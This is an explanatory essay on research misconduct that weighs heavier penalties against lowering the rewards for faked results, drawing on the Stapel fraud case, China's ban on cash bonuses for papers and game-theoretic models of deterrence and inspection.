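# Penalties Versus Removing the Incentive to Cheat in Research

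## What is the argument that cheating must be outweighed because temptation cannot be removed?

Research misconduct is cheating in the conduct or reporting of research, and inventing data is the clearest example. People who want less of it disagree about the remedy. Some would change what science rewards, so that striking results, including fake ones, do less for a career. Others argue that any reward worth having will tempt somebody to cheat, so the practical course is to leave the rewards alone and outweigh the temptation through lost reputation, formal punishment and procedures that make faking laborious.

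In the United States, the standard definitions come from *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the rule that the Department of Health and Human Services applies to research it funds. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record no longer matches the research. The rule also counts plagiarism as misconduct but excludes honest error.

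Questionable research practices fall below that line because they mislead without inventing anything. A researcher might report only the analyses that worked, or present a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had come first. The best known is p-hacking, which is trying many analyses and reporting those that give a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce. The boundary is blurred, since leaving out data becomes falsification once it makes the record false. Still, most of these practices never lead to a misconduct hearing.

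Retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Most large publishers follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which treats retraction as a way to correct the literature. One of them, MDPI, stresses in *Amending the Scientific Record* that the purpose is not to punish authors. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's updated guidelines also tell journals to retract papers with fictitious authors and papers from paper mills, the businesses that sell fabricated articles. An author whose paper is retracted for fraud will probably still experience it as a punishment, and people who argue for deterrence usually count it as one.

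### The bank-robbery argument

The commenter Edman274 gives a short version of the case for penalties in *It's Not the Incentives*, a thread of 28 April 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The comment uses terms from game theory. To defect is to break a rule that others keep, for private gain. The incentive to defect is how much more a person gains by cheating undetected than by being honest.

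Edman274 assumes that people try to get good consequences and avoid bad ones, whether or not they consciously calculate them. So anything people value gives somebody a reason to get it dishonestly. As long as money matters, somebody will have an incentive to rob a bank. A society where money did not matter might lose that incentive, but it would also have no banks.

On this account, research works the same way. If good results bring jobs and grants, then so do faked results that pass for good ones. The only way to stop that would be to make results irrelevant, and then, the commenter jokes, high school dropouts would be asking for grants to build baking soda volcanoes. If funders instead paid people for how well they justify a project and ignored the results, applicants would have a reason to cheat on the justification, so removing one reward for cheating would create another.

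If the temptation can't be removed, the argument goes, cheating has to be treated like bank robbery, which society makes difficult and punishes with jail and disgrace. Edman274 lists three disincentives: reputational harm, compulsory pre-registration (filing a dated public plan of a study before seeing the data), and open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The commenter doesn't explain how open-access journals discourage faking.

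The reasoning about rewards is sound as far as it goes, but it shows only that the reward for cheating can never reach zero. It does not show that the reward cannot shrink. A bank has no power over the value of money, yet it can keep less cash in the till. (The psychologist Uri Simonsohn has a different reason for leaving rewards alone, which is that fabricators would simply switch to faking whatever paid next; Simonsohn (2015), in *Reducing Fraud in Science*, sets it out.)

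The comparison with robbery also makes deterrence in research look more promising than it is. Bank staff know at once that they have been robbed, and the police only have to find out who did it, whereas journal editors who publish invented data usually do not know that anything has happened.

### Yarkoni's post and the Stapel confession

The thread was about *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (2018), a blog post by the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni. Yarkoni objects to how scientists talk about bad practices such as p-hacking. One points out the problem, another agrees but blames the incentives, and everybody moves on. Yarkoni accepts that perverse incentives exist but denies that they excuse anyone.

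He gives nine reasons, of uneven strength. Blaming incentives could excuse anything, including fabrication. It also ignores the victims, since success in science is close to zero-sum in the short run and people who cut corners take places from those who did the work properly. People who blame incentives seldom have data showing that honesty would have hurt them. The benefit of cheating is probably small, since cutting corners might raise a graduate student's chance of a tenure-track post (a job that can become permanent) from 7% to 11%. In his experience, those who promise to reform once they have tenure rarely do. Cutting corners may even hurt a career in the long run, because the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when other teams repeat the studies, is destroying reputations that once looked secure. His last reason is that taxpayers pay scientists to find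 out the truth.

His main example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist whose fraud came to light in September 2011. The chairs of the three university committees that investigated Stapel, including Levelt (2013), counted 55 fraudulent papers among his 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in 10 more. Ten doctoral dissertations he supervised were also at least partly fraudulent.

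The statistician Andrew Gelman (2011) posted a reader's translation of the interim findings, which describe how Stapel carried out his fraud. He would work out a hypothesis with a junior researcher and carefully prepare the questionnaires and other materials. He then drove off with them, supposedly to schools where paid assistants would run the study. Later he gave the junior researcher a finished dataset, which the researcher analysed in good faith and used to draft the paper. When collaborators asked to see the questionnaires, Stapel told them that a close collaboration deserved mutual trust, and sometimes hinted that their position was not guaranteed. Young whistleblowers exposed him, but by Levelt's account his 70 co-authors, the journals' reviewers and the 18 committees that examined his doctoral students had suspected nothing.

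In his public statement, in the same translation, Stapel blamed the environment: "I could not withstand the pressure to score, to publish, to be better." He also denied acting out of self-interest, which Gelman's commenters found hard to believe. Discover's *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud* quotes a more candid passage from his memoir, in which he describes using "grey" methods to improve data for years. He says that one day, when even those would not produce the result, he went a step further because he badly wanted to belong and to be really good.

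Yarkoni says nobody he knows accepts incentives as an excuse for Stapel's fraud. Colleagues who blame incentives for their own p-hacking conclude that something must be wrong with Stapel himself, since they face the same pressures and do not invent data. Yarkoni agrees and infers, awkwardly for them, that the pressures can be resisted. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), the investigating committees held Stapel fully and solely responsible for the fraud, but also criticised a research culture of "careless, selective and uncritical handling" of data that let it continue for years.

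### Shah and Shulman reply

The post drew a long argument on the forum LessWrong. The sharpest critic, the computer scientist Rohin Shah, goes through all nine points in his review in the thread *Tal Yarkoni*. He thinks the Stapel example backfires, because if no one accepted the excuse, then appealing to incentives does not excuse anything, and a single extreme case is weak evidence about everyone else. He calls the demand for data one-sided because Yarkoni supplies none. He agrees that people seldom reform after tenure. To the last point, that honesty is simply the job, Shah replies that a job description does not make people follow it, and that what an employer gets depends on the incentives it gives.

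This argument rests on a claim about selection. In an earlier comment, Shah imagined 100 new PhD students who committed to refusing every bad incentive. He guessed that about 2 would become professors, compared with perhaps 20 otherwise. When another user pressed him, he lowered both figures because the usual success rate seems to be 3 to 5 in 100, but he kept the tenfold gap. He admits that these numbers are guesses. If he is right, asking why academics don't just ignore the incentives is futile, because most of those who did have left.

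Carl Shulman, another researcher on the forum, replied that most people in the fields Yarkoni had in mind used questionable practices, as surveys and other data indicate. But a substantial minority did not, and some of them had careers. He added that the damage these practices do is now public knowledge, and that those who continue are disproportionately tenured, so they risk losing grants, speaking fees and old claims to fame rather than their jobs. This is a good reply to the defence that people have no choice. It is weaker against Shah's estimate, since a strong filter against honest researchers would still leave a minority of them.

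Nearly all of this dispute is about questionable practices, and the two sides hardly differ on fabrication. Shah thinks deliberate fraud is rare and doesn't object to punishing it, and Yarkoni doubts that many researchers ever have to fight the impulse to manipulate their data. The bank-robbery argument is about fabrication, so most of the disagreement over Yarkoni's post doesn't bear on it.

### Shame as a penalty

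Edman274 also argues that blaming the system removes a penalty, and sides with Yarkoni for that reason. Bank robbers expect disgrace. If the public instead saw robbery as the natural product of a badly designed economy, robbers could expect sympathy and would have less to deter them. On this view, moral blame is useful even if incentives do drive behaviour. Yarkoni reaches the same conclusion for a different reason: he thinks conscience can hold out against incentives, while Edman274 treats blame as one more incentive.

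There is some evidence that people do not feel ashamed of questionable practices when everyone around them uses them. Yarkoni recalls that scientists used to look uncomfortable when someone challenged their methods, but says that in recent years they have tended to shrug. Similarly, Error Statistics' *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2013) highlights a passage of the Stapel investigators' final report in which researchers defended violations of proper method as "what I have learned in practice".

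The claim that talk of incentives erodes the penalty for faking data looks weak. Stapel blamed the system at length, in a profession that was already complaining about its incentives, and it did him almost no good. By 2015, journals had retracted 58 of his papers. People can explain a crime without forgiving it, just as a bank can prosecute a robber and still install a better vault. Supporting the claim would take evidence that people who hear such talk judge fabricators more leniently, and neither Edman274 nor Yarkoni offers any.

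Others in the *It's Not the Incentives* thread saw the opposite danger. One wrote that letting a guilty person escape because everyone blames the system is bad, but leaving the system unchanged because everyone blames the person is catastrophic. Another replied that people who blame the system often have no intention of changing it. Both remarks seem true of some people, but neither settles how much shame deters cheating.

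### The break-even rule

A little arithmetic shows what the penalties have to achieve. Let B be the gain from an undetected fake, over what honesty would have brought. Let g be the net loss if the fake comes to light, measured from the same honest baseline, and let d be the probability that it does. On average, faking then brings

(1 − d)B − dg.

This is negative, and faking is not worthwhile, when d exceeds B/(B + g), or equivalently when the loss g exceeds B(1 − d)/d. The loss must be larger than the gain at d = 0.5, more than 19 times the gain at d = 0.05, and more than 99 times the gain at d = 0.01.

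The career guesses from the LessWrong dispute illustrate how demanding this is, though both men had corner-cutting in mind and neither had data. These calculations count only the academic post and assume that exposure ends all hope of one. On Yarkoni's figures, cheating raises the chance of a post from 7% to 11%, so a cheat gains 4 points if undetected and loses 7 if exposed. Cheating stops being worthwhile when d, the chance of exposure, passes 4/11, about 36%. Shah would not be surprised if, for the people who do become professors, following the incentives had raised the chance from 20% to 80%. The gain is then 60 points and the loss 20, so d has to pass 75%.

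Those thresholds are high because expulsion can take away only what a researcher would have gained by being honest. For most graduate students that is a small chance of an academic job, though established professors have more to lose. If cheating is rarely detected, deterring graduate students takes a penalty that reaches beyond the academic career, such as prison, repayment of money, or a disgrace that follows them into other work.

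Late exposure can make the problem worse. A user called bsder pointed out in the same thread that a fraud who becomes famous and is caught ten years later may already have earned more than thirty honest years would have paid. In that case g is negative, so the threshold B/(B + g) rises above 1 and no probability of detection is high enough. The user concluded that lying "almost always comes out ahead". That is too strong, because it depends on the fraud becoming famous early and being exposed late. But Stapel committed fraud for years and was a star for most of that time.

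The rule has a gap that favours Yarkoni. It leaves out conscience, which costs the cheat something whether or not anyone ever finds out. Call that cost c. Faking now fails to pay when c + dg exceeds (1 − d)B. At d = 0.05, a bad conscience worth 0.95 of the gain does the whole job alone, where outside punishment has to reach 19 times the gain. Edman274 asserts that most people leave banks alone because of jail and disgrace. It seems at least as likely that most of them think robbery is wrong, and that the penalties matter for the remainder. (The rule also treats d as a fixed number, when in practice those who check papers may look harder if they expect more cheating.)

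### Two claims that need separate evidence

Edman274's argument depends on two claims. The first is that nobody can remove the reward for faked results without also removing it for real ones. The second is that institutions can make penalties large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh that reward. Edman274 argues only for the first claim and relies on the example of a bank, where the alarm goes off, for the second.

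The argument makes two independent claims, that temptation cannot be removed and that penalties can outweigh it, and each needs its own evidence. Temptation might be permanent while so few fakes are caught that no realistic penalty matters, in which case the argument identifies a problem but offers no solution. Or penalties might work well and rewards might also be easy to lower, and then the choice between them would depend on cost and side effects. A finding that cash bonuses for papers increase fraud would not show whether retractions deter it, and a very low detection rate would not prove that anyone knows how to redesign hiring.

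Reducing the rewards for cheating can help even if some temptation remains. At a 5% chance of detection, halving B, the gain from cheating, cuts the loss needed to deter it from 19 times the original gain to 9.5 times, with no extra policing.

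## Can the reward for faking results be removed, and does lowering it reduce misconduct?

The reward for results has two parts, which Edman274 treats as one. The first is a successful career, which brings a salary, a laboratory and some standing among colleagues. The second is the extra reward researchers often get for reporting one result rather than another, as when a journal publishes a trial because the drug worked but would have rejected the same trial if the drug had done nothing. Nobody can remove the first without abolishing paid science, but editors and hiring committees create most of the second and could stop doing so.

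A small calculation shows how much temptation that would remove. Say a study has probability p of giving a positive result, meaning one that finds an effect. A positive result is worth V to the researcher, and a null result, which finds no effect, is worth N. Running the study costs S in time and effort. Honest work then brings pV + (1 − p)N − S on average, while a researcher who invents a positive result and escapes detection gets V and skips the work. The difference is the B of the break-even rule:

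B = (1 − p)(V − N) + S.

So B depends on the gap between V and N. With the illustrative values p = 0.3, V = 10, N = 2 and S = 1, B is 6.6. If journals and employers valued both results equally, B would drop to 1 even if V stayed at 10. In this example, Edman274's first claim, that the two rewards can't be separated, is wrong about most of B.

Fabricating data saves labour, S, and that saving is worth more when papers are worth more, because the fabricator can spend the time on further papers. Stapel saved this labour in each of the dozens of studies for which he invented data. Falsification is different because a researcher who has run a study and got a null result has already done that work. Altering the data gains exactly V − N, so closing that gap removes the reason to do it. The same is true of p-hacking.

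Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist, are the most direct attempt to remove the reward for faking results. They can't remove all of it, because a company will still want its drug to work and a professor known for a theory will still want the data to support it.

### Paying for what can be counted

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why tying pay closely to a measured task can backfire even when nobody cheats. They considered a job with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If time spent on one task makes the other more burdensome, raising pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, teachers who earn bonuses for test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary, even if the other task is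 easy to measure.

In a simple version for research, a researcher puts effort x into producing papers and effort y into checking them, and the total burden is ½x² + ½y² + ½xy. The last term makes each task harder the more the researcher does of the other. The researcher values each unit of checking at 1, out of pride in accuracy. The university pays w for each unit of x and nothing for y, which it cannot see. The researcher's best choice is x = (w − 0.5)/0.75 and y = (1 − 0.5w)/0.75. At w = 1, each is two-thirds. At w = 1.5, output doubles to 4/3 and checking halves to 1/3. At w = 2, output is 2 and checking stops, although the researcher takes as much pride in accuracy as before.

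This theory is about neglect, and fabrication is its limiting case, in which an employer can count a paper that has no research behind it. In the example, cutting w from 2 to 1 restores the checking but reduces output by two-thirds.

In 2012, the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl made the reformers' case for their own field. They contrasted the "fundamental but abstract" motive of getting a finding right with the concrete motive of getting it published, in a passage that the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright quotes in *On fraud* (2016). They wanted accuracy to be able to compete with publication as a motive.

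A second version of the case relies on selection and doesn't need researchers to respond to incentives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that research methods spread when they help careers, as traits spread in evolution. Labs use different methods, which affect how well they succeed, and new labs adopt the methods of successful ones. This can happen without researchers cheating or being aware of any pressure.

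Selection of this sort can work quickly. Suppose each careful lab publishes two papers for every three from a hasty lab, and new labs copy old ones in proportion to their output. If a tenth of labs are hasty at the start, about 14% are hasty after one generation and 86% after ten, even though no lab changes its habits.

Penalties that rely on people weighing risks have little effect here. Stewart and Plotkin (2020) note in *The natural selection of good science* that, in some analyses, bad science persists even when labs are rewarded for replicating studies and penalized for findings that fail to replicate. In their own, more hopeful model, good science can survive pressure to publish if labs can spend effort on theory to pick out hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Surprisingly, labs in the model do better science when they have to choose between a good and a poor set of hypotheses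 than when they are simply given the good set.

The selection argument fits p-hacking much better than fabrication, because students can only inherit methods they know about. Stapel's students analysed his data in good faith, so they could not have copied his fabrication.

### Would fabricators fake something else?

Simonsohn's prediction that fabricators would switch rests on the idea that they want the life of a successful scientist. Changing the incentives enough to put them off would mean making that life less appealing. (He jokes that committee meetings may finally have a use.)

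Simonsohn's objection is a good one against replacing one reward with another. If universities started rewarding elaborate methods sections, fabricators would write elaborate methods sections. The objection is weaker against closing the gap between V and N, because once any completed study counts the same, faking a result has no advantage except saving labour. It still applies to people who fake results to save labour, and they may well be the worst offenders.

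He also thinks the link between exciting results and fraud lacks evidence, since most fake research is dull and Stapel mostly published dry experiments that agreed with the existing literature. Fraud seems common in top journals partly because people look there, while fabricators whose papers nobody reads don't get caught. He is right to warn against judging from famous cases, but a dull experiment that agrees with the literature is still a positive result, and Stapel might have struggled to publish the same experiment with a null result. Stapel also began inventing data after "grey" methods had failed, as one would expect if positive results are rewarded more than null ones.

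Simonsohn's remaining objection is that even if rewarding exciting results did cause some fraud, journals should not necessarily stop, because it is useful for scientists to chase the questions with the most upside. But journals can reward work on important questions whatever the answer. Simonsohn agrees that journals should publish interesting questions with inconclusive answers, and he thinks universities should ignore the number of papers when they hire. He doesn't expect either change to reduce fraud.

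### Lying for the truth

Bright challenges the hope that scientists would commit less fraud if they cared more about truth. In his model, several scholars study a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Each runs an experiment that points to one answer, possibly the wrong one, and only that scholar sees the result. Each then publishes an answer, and the field adopts the one with the most support. A scholar commits fraud by publishing a different answer from the one their experiment pointed to.

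The scholars want different things. A pure credit seeker wants the field to adopt his or her published answer. A pure truth seeker wants the field to adopt the true answer, whoever published it. A mixed scholar wants to have published the true answer and to see the field adopt it.

Bright works through a case in which three scholars choose between two answers, K and J, by majority vote. The third scholar's data point to J, but this scholar suspects that the data are misleading, believes the truth is K, and expects the other two to split, so the third paper will decide the vote. A credit seeker in this position gets credit for either answer, so even a slight risk of punishment makes honesty the better choice. A truth seeker will tell what Bright calls a noble lie and publish K, because that is the only way to lead the field to the answer they believe is true.

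The case has eight possible situations, since either answer may be true and the other two scholars can publish in four combinations. If the third scholar's data point to J, a pure credit seeker gains by lying in two of the eight, and a pure truth seeker also gains in two, though not the same two. The mixed scholar, the type that Nosek and his colleagues hoped to produce, gains by lying in three. These situations need not be equally likely, so the counts don't show how much fraud to expect. But Bright proves the general point that turning credit seekers into mixed scholars can create new temptations. These tempt scientists who think they can sway the field, so the most influential are the most likely to lie to promote what they believe is true.

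Truth seekers in the model stop lying if they are almost certain that their own data are right. Bright doesn't recommend such certainty, because scientists would then trust their own experiment over everybody else's.

It is hard to know how often people tell noble lies. Bright's clearest example comes from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when makers of scientific atlases openly drew idealised specimens because they feared that an accurate drawing of one odd plant would mislead readers. He concedes that love of truth is difficult to separate from love of credit in modern fraud.

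The model also leaves out the gap between V and N, because Bright's scholars can publish whatever they find. He acknowledges that some real fraud may come from the belief that certain results are easier to publish. He therefore has a strong reply to people who think that urging scientists to love truth will reduce fraud, but little reply to people who want journals to treat null results fairly.

### Retractions and the pressure to publish

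Much of the evidence that pressure causes fraud consists of explanations from people who have been caught. Simonsohn gives it little weight, because the guilty have a motive to blame something else and are unlikely to say that they enjoyed tricking everyone. *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), a report by the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, draws partly on this kind of source. It cites an analysis of misconduct case files that found professional stress, organisational climate and personality among the causes and rationalisations. It also covers Elizabeth Goodwin, a Wisconsin researcher who falsified information in a 2005 grant application. A colleague blamed the "extreme pressure" to find funding, but he was guessing at her motive, even though he was not defending himself.

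Some of the report's other evidence doesn't depend on offenders. In focus groups, scientists described strong temptations to cut corners, though none said they had committed or seen misconduct. In a 1995 survey, respondents who saw their departments as more competitive were also more likely to have observed misconduct. The survey is better evidence, but the same people judged both competitiveness and misconduct, and someone unhappy with a department may notice more of each. The committee concluded that existing research could not provide compelling tests.

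Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, studied retractions rather than self-reports. They compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 papers printed next to them in the same issues, which controls for the field, the date and the journal's readiness to retract. For each paper they examined the co-author with the most retractions. If nobody had more than one, they used the first author in one analysis and the last author in another. They also studied 2,226 corrected papers, reasoning that authors who correct their own mistakes show integrity.

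As critics of cash bonuses would expect, authors in China, South Korea and Turkey, where researchers received cash for papers, were more likely to have a retraction. However, the difference was statistically significant only in the last-author analysis.

Contrary to expectation, retraction was no more likely, and in some analyses less likely, in countries where careers or university funding depend on publications. Productive and highly cited researchers had fewer retractions and more corrections, which fits some game-theoretic models in which publication pressure reduces fraud. Retraction was more likely among early-career researchers and less likely in countries with legal or institutional procedures for handling misconduct.

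The finding on career pressure has influenced this debate more than its evidence justifies. The study treats a long publication list as a sign of pressure, but the researchers under the most pressure may be those with few publications. Retractions also include only people who were caught, and eminent researchers may be underrepresented because they are harder to accuse.

The country comparisons are even weaker, as Fanelli and colleagues accept. Each category contains few countries, and the categories overlap. The United States is both a country where publications decide careers and one of three with a legal structure for handling misconduct, so its low rate could reflect enforcement. Fanelli and colleagues also could not separate fabrication from plagiarism.

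Two details fit the calculation of gains and losses from cheating quite well. Early-career researchers have less to lose if exposed, so g is small for them, though Fanelli and colleagues point out that they may also be worse at defending themselves against accusations. Authors with several retractions tended to be extremely productive but to publish in mediocre journals, as one would expect of people who skip the studies and use the time to write more papers.

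Later work hasn't settled the question. *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, a comparison of papers with duplicated images, reports that surveys support the belief that pressure to publish increases misconduct, but that analyses of the literature have repeatedly failed to find the correlations this belief implies.

### Cash for papers in China

China has come closest to testing what happens when a government tries to withdraw a reward. The physics department at Nanjing University began paying for papers around 1990, at $25 each, and other universities copied it. In *Publish or impoverish*, Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) collected 168 bonus policies from 100 universities. A paper could earn between $30 and $165,000, depending mostly on the journal. The average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, when an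 average professor's salary was, by their figures, about $8,600 a year. Universities outside the two elite tiers paid the most, although they had the smallest budgets.

The career of Professor Gao, a chemist at Heilongjiang University, seems to fit the multitask theory. He published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal by repeatedly finding and reporting new crystal structures, and he received more than half of all the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. He had worked out what the university counted when it awarded bonuses, but Quan and colleagues don't accuse him of faking anything.

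Quan and colleagues present weak evidence on fraud. They point out that corrections to papers by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, but the number of papers also grew enormously, and Fanelli and colleagues count corrections as a sign of honesty. Quan and colleagues also did not test whether universities that paid more had more misconduct, or even whether they published more papers.

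In February 2020, China's education and science ministries issued *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020), a joint opinion on how universities should use publication metrics. The ministries complained that publishing had become the goal of research and told universities to stop judging papers by the journals that printed them. According to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020), institutions had to stop paying bonuses for papers, could no longer hire or promote on the number of papers alone, and risked losing funding for special projects if they continued these practices. The science ministry issued its own measures, *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), as a one-year trial and promised to evaluate their effects afterwards.

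The reward did not fall far. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that 16 of 31 provincial science departments issued their own documents, while the rest forwarded the ministries' text. None of the 16 named anything to replace the old metrics. Some universities avoided the ban by giving each paper a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. The education ministry kept promoting the programme that uses publication and citation indicators to choose which elite universities to fund. Chinese authors published 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, a record at the time.

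Large prizes also continued, at least in some places. *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate* (Zou, 2024) describes two universities that each gave a team 1 million yuan, about $138,000, for a paper in *Nature*. One of the lead researchers also became a full professor.

Retractions of papers by Chinese authors have risen sharply since the order, from between 253 and 325 a year in 2012–2018 to 5,668 in 2023, according to *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023*. This doesn't show that the ban failed, because a journal may retract a paper years after it was written, and publishers have been retracting old papers in bulk. One publisher, Hindawi, retracted about 9,600 papers, of which some 8,200 had a Chinese co-author, according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. The same article cites a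 survey, published in 2024, in which 49% of the medical residents questioned at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to falsifying research material or fabricating results. This suggests that plenty of temptation remains, but a single survey after the ban can't show whether misconduct was worse before it.

China's ministries banned one form of payment but left promotion, university rankings and salary points in place. The reward for faking results hardly changed, so the ban doesn't show how a much smaller reward would affect misconduct.

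### When colleagues cheat

High rewards may also do damage that continues after they are removed. Le Maux, Necker and Rocaboy (2016), in *Cheat or Perish?*, a working paper from the University of Rennes, model a research institution that pays a premium for productivity but cannot see who is productive. Less productive researchers are tempted to cheat to collect the premium. Researchers also have some motivation to be honest, but it weakens as more colleagues cheat. A premium therefore increases cheating now and, by changing what people regard as normal, can increase it further in later generations.

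A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how cheating can encourage more cheating. Suppose faking brings a gain of 2 after allowing for the risk of punishment, and guilt offsets this by an amount spread evenly from 0 to 10 across researchers. In the first generation, the 20% who feel least guilty will cheat. Suppose also that in each later generation, everyone's guilt falls below its original level in proportion to the share of the previous generation that cheated. The share of cheats then rises gradually and settles at about 28%.

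If the net gain is 3 instead, cheating spreads from about 30% of people in the first generation to 43% in the second and everyone by the sixth. Cutting the gain back to 2 at that point would not reduce cheating, because it no longer troubles anybody. Only a penalty that made the net gain negative would stop it.

If anything like this is true, lowering rewards works much better before a culture has become corrupt than after, and a country that has paid bonuses for decades shouldn't expect quick results from stopping. Deterrence also matters in the model. Le Maux and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, a higher chance of detection lets the institution pay a larger premium.

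The evidence that conscience weakens when misbehaviour seems common is suggestive at best. A survey asked 934 economists which of 18 dubious practices they had used and how satisfied they were with their lives. Those who admitted to more misbehaviour were slightly less satisfied. The difference was about 0.4 points among those who thought misbehaviour affected up to 10% of research in top journals, 0.3 among those who thought it affected up to 30%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero among those who thought it more common still. But the regression's interaction term, which directly tests whether the difference depends on beliefs about colleagues, was not significant. Most of the 18 practices are also much less serious than making up data.

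### Hiring reform and funding lotteries

Reformers elsewhere have focused on how institutions judge researchers. The 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions to stop using journal-based metrics to judge individual scientists. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which began in Europe in 2022, asks its members to rely mainly on qualitative judgement by peers. Many universities and funders have signed up, but nobody appears to have shown that misconduct fell at those institutions.

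Dropping journal metrics would probably have only a modest effect. It reduces the gap between V and N only if the people who read the papers instead are content with null results, and a panel of professors may like a striking finding as much as an editor does. Peer judgement also has drawbacks. Shu and colleagues note that many Chinese scholars had thought publication metrics fairer than peer review, which they saw as open to influence from personal connections and seniority.

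Changing the terms of employment or funding changes what researchers do. The National Academies cite a comparison of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with those on ordinary government grants, which have unforgiving renewal terms. The comparison appears to support the worry that insecure funding pushes people towards safe projects. But more pressure doesn't always lower quality. Times Higher Education's *If China ends tenure, will its research excellence suffer?* mentions a 2026 study of finance professors who already had permanent posts. When their universities introduced periodic reviews, they produced 21% more working papers, and several measures of quality held steady or improved. Neither this study nor the Howard Hughes comparison measured misconduct.

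Funding lotteries narrow the gap more directly. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for some exploratory grants since 2013. Reviewers usually remove the weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. The US National Institutes of Health funded 18% of applications in 2015. If a funder with that success rate ranks every proposal, falsifying one can turn a rejection into a grant. If it draws lots among the better half, falsification can raise a proposal's chance from zero to 36%, but it doesn't help a proposal that was already in that half. A lottery would have reduced what somebody like Goodwin stood to gain from falsifying an application, but not the reward for faking a published result. As with DORA and CoARA, no one seems to have checked whether applicants to lotteries cheat less.

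## When does a heavier penalty reduce cheating, in theory?

The break-even rule assumes that a cheat cannot change d, the chance of exposure. The economist Gary Becker made the same assumption in his 1968 paper on crime and punishment, which started the modern economic theory of deterrence. In his model, criminals weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

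On this view, certainty and severity can replace each other. By the break-even rule, if the chance of exposure falls from 10% to 5%, raising the loss from 9 to 19 times the gain makes up for it. This should appeal to governments, because raising a fine costs almost nothing, while catching people is expensive. In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) describe the resulting advice to set the penalty as high as possible and spend little on enforcement. They add that this ignores officials who abuse the system or harshly punish an honest mistake.

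The advice would suit science very well, because hardly anyone has a budget for checking papers, and dismissing a professor is cheap compared with repeating the professor's experiments.

### Inspectors choose too

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that Becker's reasoning contains a basic error. Someone without an umbrella can use the probability of rain to decide whether to go out, because rain doesn't react to the decision. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught the same way, because police prefer to patrol when people speed and not to when they don't. Tsebelis calls this error the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who planned as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

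Economists call this contest an inspection game. If the police always patrol, drivers slow down. The police then have no reason to patrol, so drivers speed up again, and the police come back. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses each action just often enough to leave the other side indifferent between its options.

Oddly, how often each side acts depends on the other side's payoffs. Drivers speed just often enough that the police are indifferent between patrolling and not, which depends on the cost of patrols and the value of catching speeders. The police patrol just often enough that drivers are indifferent between speeding and not, and the fine affects only how often the police patrol. A bigger fine therefore reduces patrols and leaves speeding unchanged. Tsebelis accepts that drivers would slow down at first, but the police would respond by patrolling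 less, and speeding would return.

He applies the same reasoning to rewarding good behaviour, and concludes that welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive also reduce policing without changing the crime rate. If he is right, making faked research less rewarding would fail to reduce faking for the same reason that heavier penalties would.

### Readers as the police

Lacetera and Zirulia (2011), in *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct*, model research as an inspection game. A researcher runs a project that succeeds with probability p. A success produces an honest paper, while a failure can be published only if the researcher fakes the result. Editors and referees do not look for fraud, so they accept fakes as readily as honest papers. After publication, a reader decides whether to check the paper, for example by asking for the raw data or repeating the experiment. A check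 always exposes a fake.

B and g have their usual meanings, and a researcher who honestly reports a failed project gets nothing. The reader gets W from a paper that she leaves alone. W is positive if the paper helps her work and negative if its author is a rival. She gets G for exposing a fake, and checking reduces her payoff by k.

Readers now check with the break-even probability, d = B/(B + g), at which a researcher with a failed project does equally well by faking it or dropping it. If readers checked more often, nobody would fake and checking would be a waste of time. If they checked less often, everybody with a failed project would fake it, and in most fields checking would then be worthwhile.

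Now take the reader, and let x be the share of published papers that are fake. Leaving a paper alone brings her W. Checking it brings xG + (1 − x)W − k. The two are equal when

x = k/(G − W).

Neither B nor g appears in this formula. The amount of fraud depends on what readers gain and lose by checking, and the researcher's rewards and penalties affect only how often readers check.

Suppose half of all projects succeed, journals accept every submission, and B = 10, g = 90, G = 12, W = 0 and k = 2. Out of 100 projects, 50 succeed and researchers fake results for 10 of the 50 that fail, so 10 of the 60 published papers, or one in six, are fake. Readers check one paper in ten and expose one of the 10 fakes. The table shows what happens when one value changes and the rest stay the same.

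| Change | Papers that readers check | Papers that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 16.7% |
| Penalty g rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 16.7% |
| Gain B falls from 10 to 5 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| Checking cost k falls from 2 to 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| Reward for exposure G rises from 12 to 24 | 10% | 8.3% |

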